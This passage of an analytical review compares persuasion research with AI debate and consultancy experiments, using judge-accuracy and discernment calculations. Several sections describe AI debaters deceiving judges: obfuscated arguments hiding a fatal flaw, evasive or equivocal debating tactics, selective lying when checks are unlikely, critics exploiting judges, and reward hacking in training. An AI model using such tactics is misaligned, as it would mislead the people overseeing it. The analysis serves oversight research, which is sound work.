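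An opponent is therefore most useful when they know enough to ask the right question. Elasky and colleagues' results with AI judges fit this, since debate helped when the critic could evaluate solutions better than the judge could. But debate judges must also decide between two plausible arguments after all the facts have been revealed, and an experiment about uncovering a fact doesn't test that.

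Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, studied what competing experts choose to say and whether it helps jurors. The simplest game-theoretic account predicts that jurors should learn nothing from either expert, because an expert who benefits when jurors choose one side will say whatever favors that side. Boudreau and McCubbins found that competing experts told the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions.

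Boudreau and McCubbins reported less encouraging results a year later. *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) compared more and less sophisticated participants on easy and difficult problems. Competing testimony alone did not bring the less sophisticated participants up to the level of the others. When an AI system knows much more than its judge, the judge is in the position of the less sophisticated participants.

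These experiments come closest to removing all three mismatches, because the speakers compete, the decisions have right answers, and the experts choose their own statements. But the jurors benefited because some experts told the truth when they could have lied. In most debate experiments, one debater is assigned the wrong answer and can't make that choice, and a model trained only to win may lie more readily than people do. On this point, the human results probably overstate how well debate works.

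### Two opponents and a lay judge

The average effects in the sidedness literature are probably much smaller than the effect an opponent can have on people's decisions. In that literature, refuting an objection gains a speaker about eight more acceptances per 100 people. Adding a second fingerprint expert, who opposed the prosecution, reduced convictions by up to 44 per 100.

Whether those decisions become more accurate seems to depend on how well the judge can follow the objection. Mock jurors did better when someone identified a specific flaw and the jurors could see why it mattered. Otherwise they often doubted both experts. This is a reason to expect debate to work better when the judge can check a quotation than when the debaters make competing claims about unfamiliar science.

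Distrusting both speakers also affects jurors and debate judges differently. A criminal juror who trusts neither expert can acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A debate judge has to choose an answer, so one who trusts neither debater will probably keep their first guess. This could partly explain why Rahman and colleagues' judges kept more of their correct first answers after debate. But judges who only kept their first guesses would also have corrected fewer wrong answers, and these judges corrected at least as many. They appear to have judged the arguments better than most mock jurors judged opposing experts, perhaps because comparing two answers to one question is easier than finding the flaw in a scientific study.

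## Attitude change and judge accuracy

Someone who comes to believe a false conclusion counts as a success in a sidedness experiment and as an error in a debate experiment. A style of argument that persuades more people might therefore make judges more accurate, make them less accurate or have no effect on their accuracy.

### Scoring the same judges twice

Take a consultancy in which the advisor argues for the right answer half the time. Let *a* be the chance that the judge ends up correct when the consultant is right, and *b* the chance that the judge ends up correct when the consultant is wrong. Judge accuracy is then

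accuracy = (a + b)/2.

A judge who ends up correct despite a wrong consultant has rejected the consultant's answer, so wrong consultants win the judge over with probability 1 − b. Discernment, which compares how often judges side with right and wrong consultants, is

D = a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1,

and it follows that

accuracy = 1/2 + D/2.

A researcher who studies persuasion would measure how often judges end up on the consultant's side, whichever side that is:

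S = (a + (1 − b))/2.

Accuracy depends on the difference between a and 1 − b, while persuasion depends on their average. A researcher who knows only the average can't work out the difference, except at the extremes. For instance, if judges always believe the consultant, they believe it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, so the difference is zero.

Suppose judges accept 70 of every 100 right answers and 50 of every 100 wrong ones. They reject the other 50 wrong answers, so their accuracy is (70 + 50)/2, or 60%. Suppose the consultants then raise and refute objections, and this wins them eight more acceptances per 100, the average gain in the sidedness reviews. If consultants arguing for right answers and those arguing for wrong ones gain equally, judges accept 78 right answers and 58 wrong ones. Their accuracy is (78 + 42)/2, which is still 60%.

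Consultants arguing for the right answer and those arguing for the wrong one might not gain equally from refuting objections. If a truthful speaker finds it easier to write good answers to objections, as may be the case, refutation would improve discernment. But a deceptive speaker can choose objections that are easy to answer and still get credit for candor, which could reduce discernment. The average effects of sidedness can't settle this because the classic experiments each argued for a single conclusion. In the Army study, as the Social Science Research Council explained, both versions tried to move opinion in the same direction. Such an experiment can measure persuasion toward a true conclusion or toward a false one, but calculating discernment requires both measurements.

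### How persuasive the COVID-19 consultants were

Rahman and colleagues did have consultants argue for both right and wrong answers. They report results separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer, and combining those groups gives a and b. Judges ended up correct in 183 of the 218 sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer (83.9%) and in 86 of the 230 where the consultant argued for the wrong one (37.4%). In the other 62.6% of those wrong-answer sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant. Across all sessions, judges were correct 60.0% of the time.

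The table shows how often judges' answers matched the consultant's side before and after the conversation.

| Judges | Sided with a right consultant | Sided with a wrong consultant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream | 63% → 86% | 36% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical | 61% → 82% | 42% → 53% | 59% → 64% |

The consultants did very well by the standards of persuasion research. Half of the judges' answers matched the consultant's side before the consultant argued for it, and 73% did afterward. But agreement rose by 22 percentage points when the consultant was right and 23.5 when the consultant was wrong, so judges became no more accurate.

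Agreement with the consultant rose by about 30 points among mainstream judges and 16 among skeptics, but accuracy fell among the mainstream judges and rose among the skeptics. The gap between the groups' final accuracy could be chance (odds ratio 0.70, p = .11). Even so, a researcher who measured only agreement would have reported that consultancy worked better on the mainstream judges and missed their loss of accuracy.

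Counting how often judges change their minds is similarly misleading. Judges switched answers in 164 of 448 consultancies and only 117 of 448 debates, but 63% of the switches in debates corrected a mistake, compared with 48% in consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also report the correlation between judges' final answers and the truth, which was .20 after consultancy and .41 after debate. In Rosenthal's display, those correlations correspond to success rates of 60% and 70.5%, almost exactly the accuracies that the team measured. The sidedness literature's .08 is also a value of r, but it isn't directly comparable because it concerns acceptance, and it would be the same if every message in the literature had argued for something false.

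An average gain of eight points in persuasion could not have produced debate's advantage in this experiment. Raising accuracy by ten points requires raising discernment by twenty. To do that with an average gain of eight points, consultants would have to win over 18 more judges per 100 when right and two fewer when wrong. But 84 of every 100 judges already sided with consultants who were right, so those consultants could win over at most 16 more.

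### Advisors who are usually right

Gains in persuasion do affect accuracy if the advisor isn't right exactly half the time. If the advisor is right with probability p, the formula becomes

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b.

If an advisor is right with probability p, a style that makes the advisor d points more persuasive, whether right or wrong, changes judges' accuracy by (2p − 1)d points. With an advisor who is right 90% of the time, an eight-point gain in persuasion makes judges 6.4 points more accurate, because most of the extra answers they accept are right. With an advisor who is usually wrong, the same style makes judges less accurate. A supervisor can therefore count on the benefit only if they already know that the advisor is usually right, which the judging was supposed to help establish.

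The same formula shows how reliable a lone advisor must be to match debate. With Rahman and colleagues' figures, consultancy reaches debate's accuracy when

0.839p + 0.374(1 − p) = 0.701,

which gives a p of about .70. The corresponding figure for Michael and colleagues' human consultants was about .86, mainly because their judges did much better after debate.

This calculation assumes that judges would treat a mostly reliable consultant as they treated one that was wrong half the time. If they knew it was more reliable, they would probably trust it more, which would raise a and lower b. If judges accepted ten more answers per 100 from right and wrong consultants alike, the break-even point would fall to .64. If they accepted every answer, their accuracy would equal p, and the break-even point would be .70 again.

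A harder problem is that a consultant free to choose its side would argue for a wrong answer only when it had made a mistake itself, and judges may catch such mistakes less often than they catch wrong answers assigned at random. If judges caught only 20% of them instead of 37%, the consultant would have to be right about 78% of the time to match debate.

*Confirmation bias* offers a partial check, since its participants knew that their chatbot was usually right. They answered 71% of the questions correctly overall and 37.5% (72 of 192) of those on which the chatbot's own answer was wrong, which implies about 82% on the rest. Rahman and colleagues' figures of 37.4% and 83.9% are close to these last two, even though the subjects, the models and what participants knew about the advisor all differed.

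Some of that closeness must be luck. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the chatbot ended up arguing for the right answer. Leaving those out gives 52 out of 172, or 30%.

The participants' 71% was also significantly below the 75% the chatbot scored alone (p = .007), so they would have done better on average by accepting every answer. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply the same for any consultant who is right more than about 70% of the time, provided judges stay as trusting as they were. But accepting every answer would be a poor way to supervise an AI system because it would never catch a mistake.

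### Whether the classic messages were true

The Army's commentator said the war with Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Japan announced its surrender on August 15, a little over three months later. About three in four of the soldiers in the study had expected a shorter war, and they were right. Schramm's reprint of the study classes their opinion as "unfavorable", meaning unfavorable to the commentator's position.

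The net effects of 40% and 42% therefore measure how far the talks moved soldiers away from the truth. Among the men who were right at first, a net 48% lengthened their estimates after the two-sided talk, compared with 36% after the one-sided talk. If the soldiers had been judges and the talks had been scored on the judges' accuracy, the more persuasive talk would have received the lower score.

The commentator wasn't lying. The researchers picked the topic because there were arguments on both sides and most military experts thought the evidence favored a long war. The atomic bomb was still secret. The talks also left out possible Soviet help, which 41% of the men were counting on, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on August 8. Historians disagree about how much Soviet entry into the war contributed to the surrender, but the men who marked the two-sided talk down for leaving out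 Soviet help had noticed an argument it should have addressed.

Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment also involved a forecast. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, a history of the field by Lowery and De Fleur, describes the recordings, which the researchers played to high school students. In both versions, the speaker said that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in quantity for at least five years. In the one-sided version, the speaker argued that Soviet scientists did not yet have all the crucial secrets and that Soviet industry was too weak. In the two-sided version, the speaker added that the Soviets had many first-rate atomic scientists and that their industry had recovered greatly since the war. In the opposing message a week later, a second speaker argued that the Soviets had probably developed the bomb already and would be making large numbers within two years.

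The researchers asked how long it would be before the Russians were "really producing large numbers of atomic bombs". The answer depends on what counts as a large number. According to George Mason University Libraries' *Ever Present Fear of Atomic Attack and Atomic Energy*, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman announced it on September 23. The students probably heard the talks before the announcement, since the second speaker said only that the Soviets had "probably" succeeded. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP, lists 5 Soviet warheads for 1950, 25 for 1951, 50 for 1952, 120 for 1953 and 150 for 1954.

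If the experiment took place in 1949, the first speaker was right only if "in quantity" means something like 150 bombs. The second speaker was roughly right if 25 bombs count as "in quantity". On most readings, the second speaker came closer.

In the experiment's best-known result, students who had heard the two-sided talk held on to their new opinion better when the second speaker attacked it. Persuasion researchers count that as a success, and it became one of the main reasons for recommending two-sided messages. But the two-sided talk probably helped these students keep a mistaken estimate after hearing a better one, and the designers of AI debate want to avoid judges who resist correction in this way.

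As in the Army study, the speaker's forecast was close to informed opinion at the time, or even more accurate. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* reports that in 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led its Los Alamos laboratory, thought the Soviets were a decade away from building an atomic bomb. An honest advisor who shared their view would have misled the students even more.

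Persuasion researchers sometimes moved people away from the truth on other factual questions too. Janis gave 78 male college students messages predicting the number of movie theaters, the meat supply and the time until a cure for the common cold. According to Lowery and De Fleur, each prediction was lower than any of the students' own estimates, and about two-thirds of the students lowered theirs. Those who lowered their estimates for the common cold became less accurate, since decades passed without a cure. Janis was studying what kind of person is easy to persuade, so the messages didn't need to be true.

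A few wrong forecasts do not show that persuasive messages generally mislead people. If the Army's commentator had argued equally well for a short war, the same net effect would have made the soldiers more accurate, but the sidedness reviews would have recorded the same effect size for both talks.

### Questions without a correct answer

The soldiers and students were answering questions with correct answers, but many sidedness experiments have tried to sell a product or win support for a policy. Lowery and De Fleur illustrate the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages with the question of whether children should watch less television. People can be better or worse informed about television, but their answers to that question can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so a and b have no values. Even the health truisms in McGuire's inoculation experiment included recommendations, such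 as a yearly visit to the doctor, that can be sensible for some people and wasteful for others.

The averages from Allen and O'Keefe combine experiments of all these kinds and don't separate true conclusions from false ones. We can't convert .08 into a change in accuracy by assuming that half the messages were true, because many of them were neither true nor false.

The audiences also had different tasks. The Army asked for each soldier's "best guess", but the soldiers believed they were helping to evaluate a radio program, and nothing depended on their being right. Rahman and colleagues' judges knew they were deciding whether a claim was true. They had to write at least 50 characters of feedback after each round and explain their final decision. People may examine an argument more closely when they have to reach a verdict.

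It isn't clear how much difference this makes. In *Confirmation bias*, the researchers told half the participants that they would earn a £6 bonus if an AI model that imitated how they questioned the chatbot became at least ten points more accurate on similar questions. The offer had no significant effect on participants' own accuracy. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, just short of the target. The bonus was for a good method of questioning, so paying participants directly for correct answers might have worked better.

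### Careful readers and good arguments

Someone defending the inference could reply that careful readers respond to good arguments, and that true conclusions tend to have better arguments. On this view, anything that makes people think harder, including hearing the other side, should make persuasion more likely to lead them to true conclusions.

O'Keefe reviews good evidence for the first part in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. Persuasion researchers call thinking about the issue *elaboration*, and they estimate it by asking people, after they read a message, to list the thoughts they had. One way they increase it is by choosing a topic that affects the reader personally. They then compare strong messages, which have good evidence, important consequences and sound reasoning, with weak ones, which have poor evidence, trivial points and bad reasoning. Strong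 messages are generally more persuasive, and their advantage grows when people think more about the message.

However, "strong" doesn't mean "true" in these experiments. O'Keefe's classic example is a 1981 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, in which students heard strong or weak arguments for making university seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Both sets of arguments had the same conclusion, so whether the exam was a good idea didn't depend on which set students heard. O'Keefe also cautions that defining argument quality is complicated. Researchers in this tradition have often chosen strong arguments by testing which ones made readers think mostly favorable thoughts. This method finds convincing arguments, which can have false conclusions.

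Whether careful thinking improves accuracy depends on how often each side has a strong argument. Suppose more careful thinking makes judges accept ten more of every 100 strong arguments and ten fewer of every 100 weak ones. If 80% of truthful speakers and 50% of deceptive ones have strong arguments, truthful speakers gain a net six acceptances per 100 and deceptive ones gain none. Discernment rises by six points and accuracy by three. But if 80% of both have strong arguments, both gain six acceptances per 100, and judges are no more accurate than before.

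The Army talks gave good arguments for a false conclusion. They used official information, and most experts agreed with them. Schooling didn't reliably protect the soldiers from being persuaded. High school graduates moved toward the conclusion less than the other men after the one-sided talk (35% compared with 46%) but more after the two-sided talk (49% compared with 31%). This fits a view that Lowery and De Fleur attribute to later work by Hovland and colleagues, that intelligent people are harder to persuade with unsupported claims and easier to persuade with impressive logical arguments. Such people would judge well only if the impressive arguments were usually on the right side.

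Participants in *Confirmation bias* were somewhat sensitive to whether the chatbot was right. After they questioned it, their odds on its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. But better reasoners were only slightly more accurate. Accuracy correlated .25 with numeracy and .15 with skill at judging logical arguments. It did not correlate significantly with a test of whether people stop to question an answer that first seems right, although that habit is probably the closest of the three to careful scrutiny.

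An opponent in a debate could strengthen the connection between argument quality and truth by exposing flaws that even a careful reader would miss. Elaboration research can't show how often this happens, because participants usually see only one side's arguments.

### Measuring discernment directly

Researchers who study misinformation face a similar problem, because a warning about fake news may lower people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. They therefore show people both kinds of headline and measure *truth discernment*, usually the average belief in true headlines minus the average belief in false ones. This is the same quantity as D, with true and false headlines in place of right and wrong consultants.

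Some of these researchers also use *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell true from false from how readily they believe things in general. The theory imagines that each message seems convincing to some degree, and that people accept any message above a personal threshold. True messages seem more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. If the scores for each kind form bell curves of the same width, the distance between the curves is

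d′ = z(a) − z(1 − b),

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A larger d′ means that people can tell the two kinds apart better. A lower threshold only means that they accept more of both.

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the judges' d′ was 0.58 for their first answers and 0.67 for their final ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their threshold for agreeing fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The consultants therefore made judges much more willing to agree but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

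This also helps answer a common objection to using consultancy as a baseline, which is that its judges do badly mainly because they are too trusting. Judges with the same d′ and no tendency to favor the consultant would have been right about 63% of the time. Trust therefore accounts for roughly three of the ten percentage points separating consultancy from debate, and judges seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a debate. In the 433-question experiment with an AI judge, canceling out the judge's trust in consultants closed only four of the nine points between consultancy and debate.

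Rahman and colleagues also used a measure of attitude change that sidedness researchers could easily adopt. They calculated how far each judge's confidence moved toward the correct answer, counting movement away from it as negative, so that only movement toward the truth counted as success. After debate, the average shift was +15.3 points for mainstream judges and +14.6 for skeptics. After consultancy, it was −12.6 for mainstream judges and +6.9 for skeptics, though the skeptics' shift after consultancy could be due to chance.

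Researchers could test whether two-sided messages make people more accurate by writing four leaflets about the masks. Two would argue that surgical masks work better than cloth ones, but only one of these would raise and answer objections. The other two would argue the opposite in the same two ways. Each reader would see one leaflet and decide whether surgical masks work better. Comparing the two-sided leaflets with the one-sided ones would show whether raising and answering objections improves discernment or just makes both conclusions more persuasive.

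Such an experiment would use several claims, so that the result didn't depend on one set of leaflets. It would need about 800 readers for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain in accuracy, and about 4,900 for the same chance of detecting a four-point gain.

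## Experimenters' messages and AI arguments made to win

A researcher comparing leaflets about masks has no reason to care which conclusion readers accept. An AI debater in training earns a reward whenever the judge picks its answer. The two kinds of message differ more clearly in how hard anyone tried to make them win than in how honest they are, because the messages in the older research were not always honest.

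### How experimenters wrote their messages

The Army talks about the war with Japan were factually careful, drawing all their material from official releases by the War Department and the Office of War Information. But Hovland and colleagues acknowledged in their chapter in Schramm's collection that the two-sided talk gave the two sides unequal space and did not make the strongest possible case for a short war.

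Before writing the talks, the team also interviewed soldiers and gave about 200 of them a questionnaire asking why they expected a long or a short war. The researchers wanted arguments "geared to the men's opinions and information".

Hovland took more liberties with the truth in a 1951 experiment with Walter Weiss, which Schramm also reprints. The experiment tested trust in sources, not sidedness. Yale students read articles on four topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. For each topic, the researchers prepared two articles that used essentially the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. They attributed each article to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others, using Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper Pravda for the submarine articles. Some of the other sources did not exist. Hovland told the students that the writers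 had tried to summarize the best information available. Since the two submarine articles contradicted each other, some students must have read a false conclusion under Oppenheimer's name.

Experimenters also supplied arguments against their own messages. McGuire had students read passages defending yearly checkups and passages attacking them, and Lumsdaine and Janis supplied both the talk about Soviet bombs and the reply to it. We can't tell from these few examples how often researchers invented evidence or sources in the hundred or so comparisons the reviews pooled.

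### Three meanings of honesty

Calling a message honest could mean that it is true, that the speaker believes it, or that nobody shaped it to exploit the audience's mistakes.

Both the old messages and AI arguments can use true facts to support a false conclusion. The Army drew a wrong conclusion from official facts, and Hovland and Weiss showed how easily the same facts can support opposite conclusions. An AI debater restricted to verified quotations can also mislead, but only through which quotations it selects and how it interprets them.

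Sincerity doesn't cleanly separate experimenters' messages from AI arguments made to win either. The Army's commentator defended what most military experts believed, but an experimenter who writes both a message and its rebuttal can't believe both. It is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, but researchers usually ask a model for its own answer before assigning it a side.

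The clearest difference is how much selection the arguments went through. The Army team consulted soldiers, wrote one pair of talks and tried them out once. It had a reason to stop there, because polishing one talk more than the other would have spoiled the comparison. Khan and colleagues' debaters produced 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Training a debater to win repeats this kind of selection many times.

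Choosing the most convincing of several drafts favors arguments that the judge overrates as well as arguments with real merit. Suppose an argument's apparent strength is its merit plus the judge's error in assessing it, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the best-looking of 16 drafts will then appear about 1.8 standard deviations stronger than the average draft, and half of that lead will be the judge's error. If the drafts differ little in merit, as they may when the answer is false, nearly all of the lead will be error.

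### What a debater can do that a leaflet cannot

Leaflet writers and debaters can both leave out unfavorable evidence or invent evidence. A debater can also respond to the judge's questions and the opponent's objections, whereas a leaflet is the same for every reader.

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people at OpenAI, using questions from a book of physics puzzles. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one.

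The dishonest debaters often avoided questions or claimed not to understand them. They used ambiguous terms and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Some broke the problem into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but in the early free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour were not reliable.

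The team responded by changing the rules. Each new round had to focus on one disputed claim, and debaters could question separate copies of their opponent, who were not allowed to coordinate their answers. A debater who kept changing the meaning of a term would then contradict themselves in front of the judge.

### Arguments too long to check

The new rules did not solve a problem that Barnes and Christiano call *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*. These are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but can't say which one.

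Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a test in cryptography, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and gives a proof based on a test for prime numbers. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to show which, and to keep doing so as the dishonest debater divides the range further. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains a mistake somewhere.

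A judge who checks only a few steps of a long argument learns very little. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If all ten are sound, a judge who started out 50% confident that the argument was honest should now be about 50.3% confident.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they thought they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments about those questions were also long, and a single error could easily undermine them.

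The problem weakens the mathematical case for debate. The result that a limited judge can settle every question in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. A single advisor could prove these conclusions to a judge who checks the proof using random choices, so having an opponent no longer extends what the judge can settle. Elasky and colleagues note that theorists have since proposed debate rules meant to reduce the problem.

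The Army's fifteen-minute talk was too short to hide a flaw among a thousand steps, and so were the debates that Carro and colleagues and Khan and colleagues showed to people, which ran to 900 words at most. Results from such short arguments may therefore overstate how well protected judges would be against a system that can write at any length.

### An assigned falsehood and a chosen one

In most debate experiments, one debater argues for a falsehood because its instructions require it to. A system that chose to deceive on its own could tell the truth whenever the judge was able to check and lie only when it expected to succeed.

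This makes assigned falsehoods an imperfect test. Suppose judges reject 55% of wrong answers on half of the questions and 20% on the second half. If researchers assign wrong answers at random, judges will reject 37.5% of them, close to the figure for Rahman and colleagues' consultants. If the advisor lies only on the second half, judges will reject 20% of its wrong answers.

An advisor who defends a wrong answer by mistake also misleads the judge, but an honest critic has a better chance of correcting an advisor who isn't trying to hide anything.

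Some models have to be pushed to argue opposing sides. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, which had been trained to be truthful, would converge on one position and express it in different words. That was one reason they required each debater to stay consistent with a true or false account of the whole subject.

### Paid persuaders and AI persuaders

The best direct comparison of human and AI persuasion toward right and wrong answers is a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Of the main study's 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

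For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Agreed when it argued for the right answer | Agreed when it argued for the wrong answer | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
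|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for right answers and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. Averaging the two cases gives 70.2% accuracy with human persuaders and about 69% with Claude. An advisor that was wrong half the time therefore did not improve average accuracy, whether it was a person or a model.

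Agreeing with a persuader who is right should be the same as answering correctly, but the two figures for Claude differ by six points. If the agreement figures are more reliable, average accuracy was about 75% with human persuaders and 71% with Claude. By either set of figures, people were slightly less accurate with Claude, the more persuasive persuader.

People agreed with Claude more often than with human persuaders, by 10.3 points for wrong answers and 3.5 points for right ones. The difference between these two increases is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about .01 if the two estimates are independent), but it arose partly because agreement with human persuaders on right answers was already about 85%, which left little room for an increase. Calculated from the average agreement rates, d′ was 1.42 with human persuaders and 1.31 with Claude. So Claude mainly made people readier to agree,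 as the consultants in the COVID-19 study did, and had much less effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers' rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no significant difference. Someone who judges a single consultancy, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, has no chance to learn this way.

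In a follow-up study, the model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the main study, but it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% agreement, compared with 28.2% for the humans). People's accuracy was 75.3% when they worked alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers and 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones.

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Liu and colleagues cite research by Costello and others in which conversations with GPT-4, which argued against conspiracy theories, durably reduced belief in them. In the quiz, the same persuader was helpful or harmful depending on which answer the researchers assigned it.

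### Training debaters to win

None of the persuaders in the quiz trained on the results of their own arguments. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so it matters more what happens when a model practices persuading the judge.

In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the course of debate training (p < .000001). The experiment used 433 questions, and the debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B. In training, the model produced pairs of speeches defending the same answer and was pushed toward the one that left the judge more confident in that answer. Training never used information about which answer was correct. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no similar rise in accuracy, even when the judge could compare two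 consultants' cases.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to a coding question and keeping the one that did best with the judge. When a proposer worked alone, choosing from more answers produced ones that persuaded the judge more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. The experiment used only ten questions, and the small gains in accuracy from choosing among more answers with a critic were not statistically significant.

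Two other teams trained debaters with full reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In both experiments, a proposer wrote a solution, a critic argued against it and a weaker model judged it. Both teams compared debate with training a proposer alone, and with training on the correct answers in place of the judge, which should give close to the best possible result.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate produced more accurate proposers than training with a lone proposer, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. The critics learned to exploit the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposers kept improving. The team calls these results "signs-of-life" because they come from a single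 random seed and the researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than the lone-proposer prompts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and harder problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead of human feedback. *Reward hacking* means a system earns more reward without getting better at the task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and one model from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

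When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth. With a critic, that correlation lasted much longer, and the proposer stayed near its best accuracy. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for proposers trained alone, 74.7% for those trained through debate and 77.3% for those trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than this two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

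That success depended on the rules. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debaters will exploit the judge unless something constrains them. The word limits also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

Showing the judge two independent solutions did not have the same benefit. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded whichever solution the judge preferred, and reward hacking began sooner than with one solution. In the 433-question experiment, though, most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare two independent cases. Comparing cases may help a judge more when the speakers haven't been trained to persuade that judge.

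Replies may also matter more during training. The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to very short answers. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer then kept the judge's verdicts more reliable than a critique alone did. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Earlier experiments found that rebuttals added little, but few of them trained the debaters under these conditions.

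Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a judge is easy to persuade of the truth. They rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing the solution. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

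### How better deception changes debate's advantage

Trained AI debaters may deceive judges more effectively than experimenters' messages did. Better deception makes both debate and consultancy less accurate, so it doesn't follow that debate will do worse than the older research suggests, or that judges will need an opponent more.

Consultancy accuracy is (a + b)/2, where b is the chance that a judge ends up correct when the consultant is wrong. If b falls by some amount and a stays the same, consultancy accuracy falls by half that amount, since only half of the consultants are deceptive. Every debate contains a deceptive debater, but it also contains a truthful one who can reply. The new advantage is

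old advantage + (loss in b)/2 − (loss in debate accuracy).

Debate's advantage therefore grows only if the debate figure falls by less than half as much as b. The table starts from Rahman and colleagues' figures of 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, and shows what would happen if b fell by ten points.

| Loss in debate accuracy | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
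| None | 70.1% | 55.0% | 15.1 |
| 3 points | 67.1% | 55.0% | 12.1 |
| 5 points | 65.1% | 55.0% | 10.1 |
| 8 points | 62.1% | 55.0% | 7.1 |

Better arguers are also more convincing when they are right, so a may rise while b falls. According to the quiz experiment's agreement figures, replacing human persuaders with Claude raised a by 3.5 points and lowered b by 10.3, which lowers accuracy with a single advisor by 3.4 points. The same replacement in a debate would increase debate's advantage only if debate's accuracy rose or fell by less than 3.4 points.

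The sidedness experiments can't be used to estimate either loss, because they had no opponent who could limit the damage and did not compare weaker and stronger deceivers. A forecast based on them could be too high or too low.

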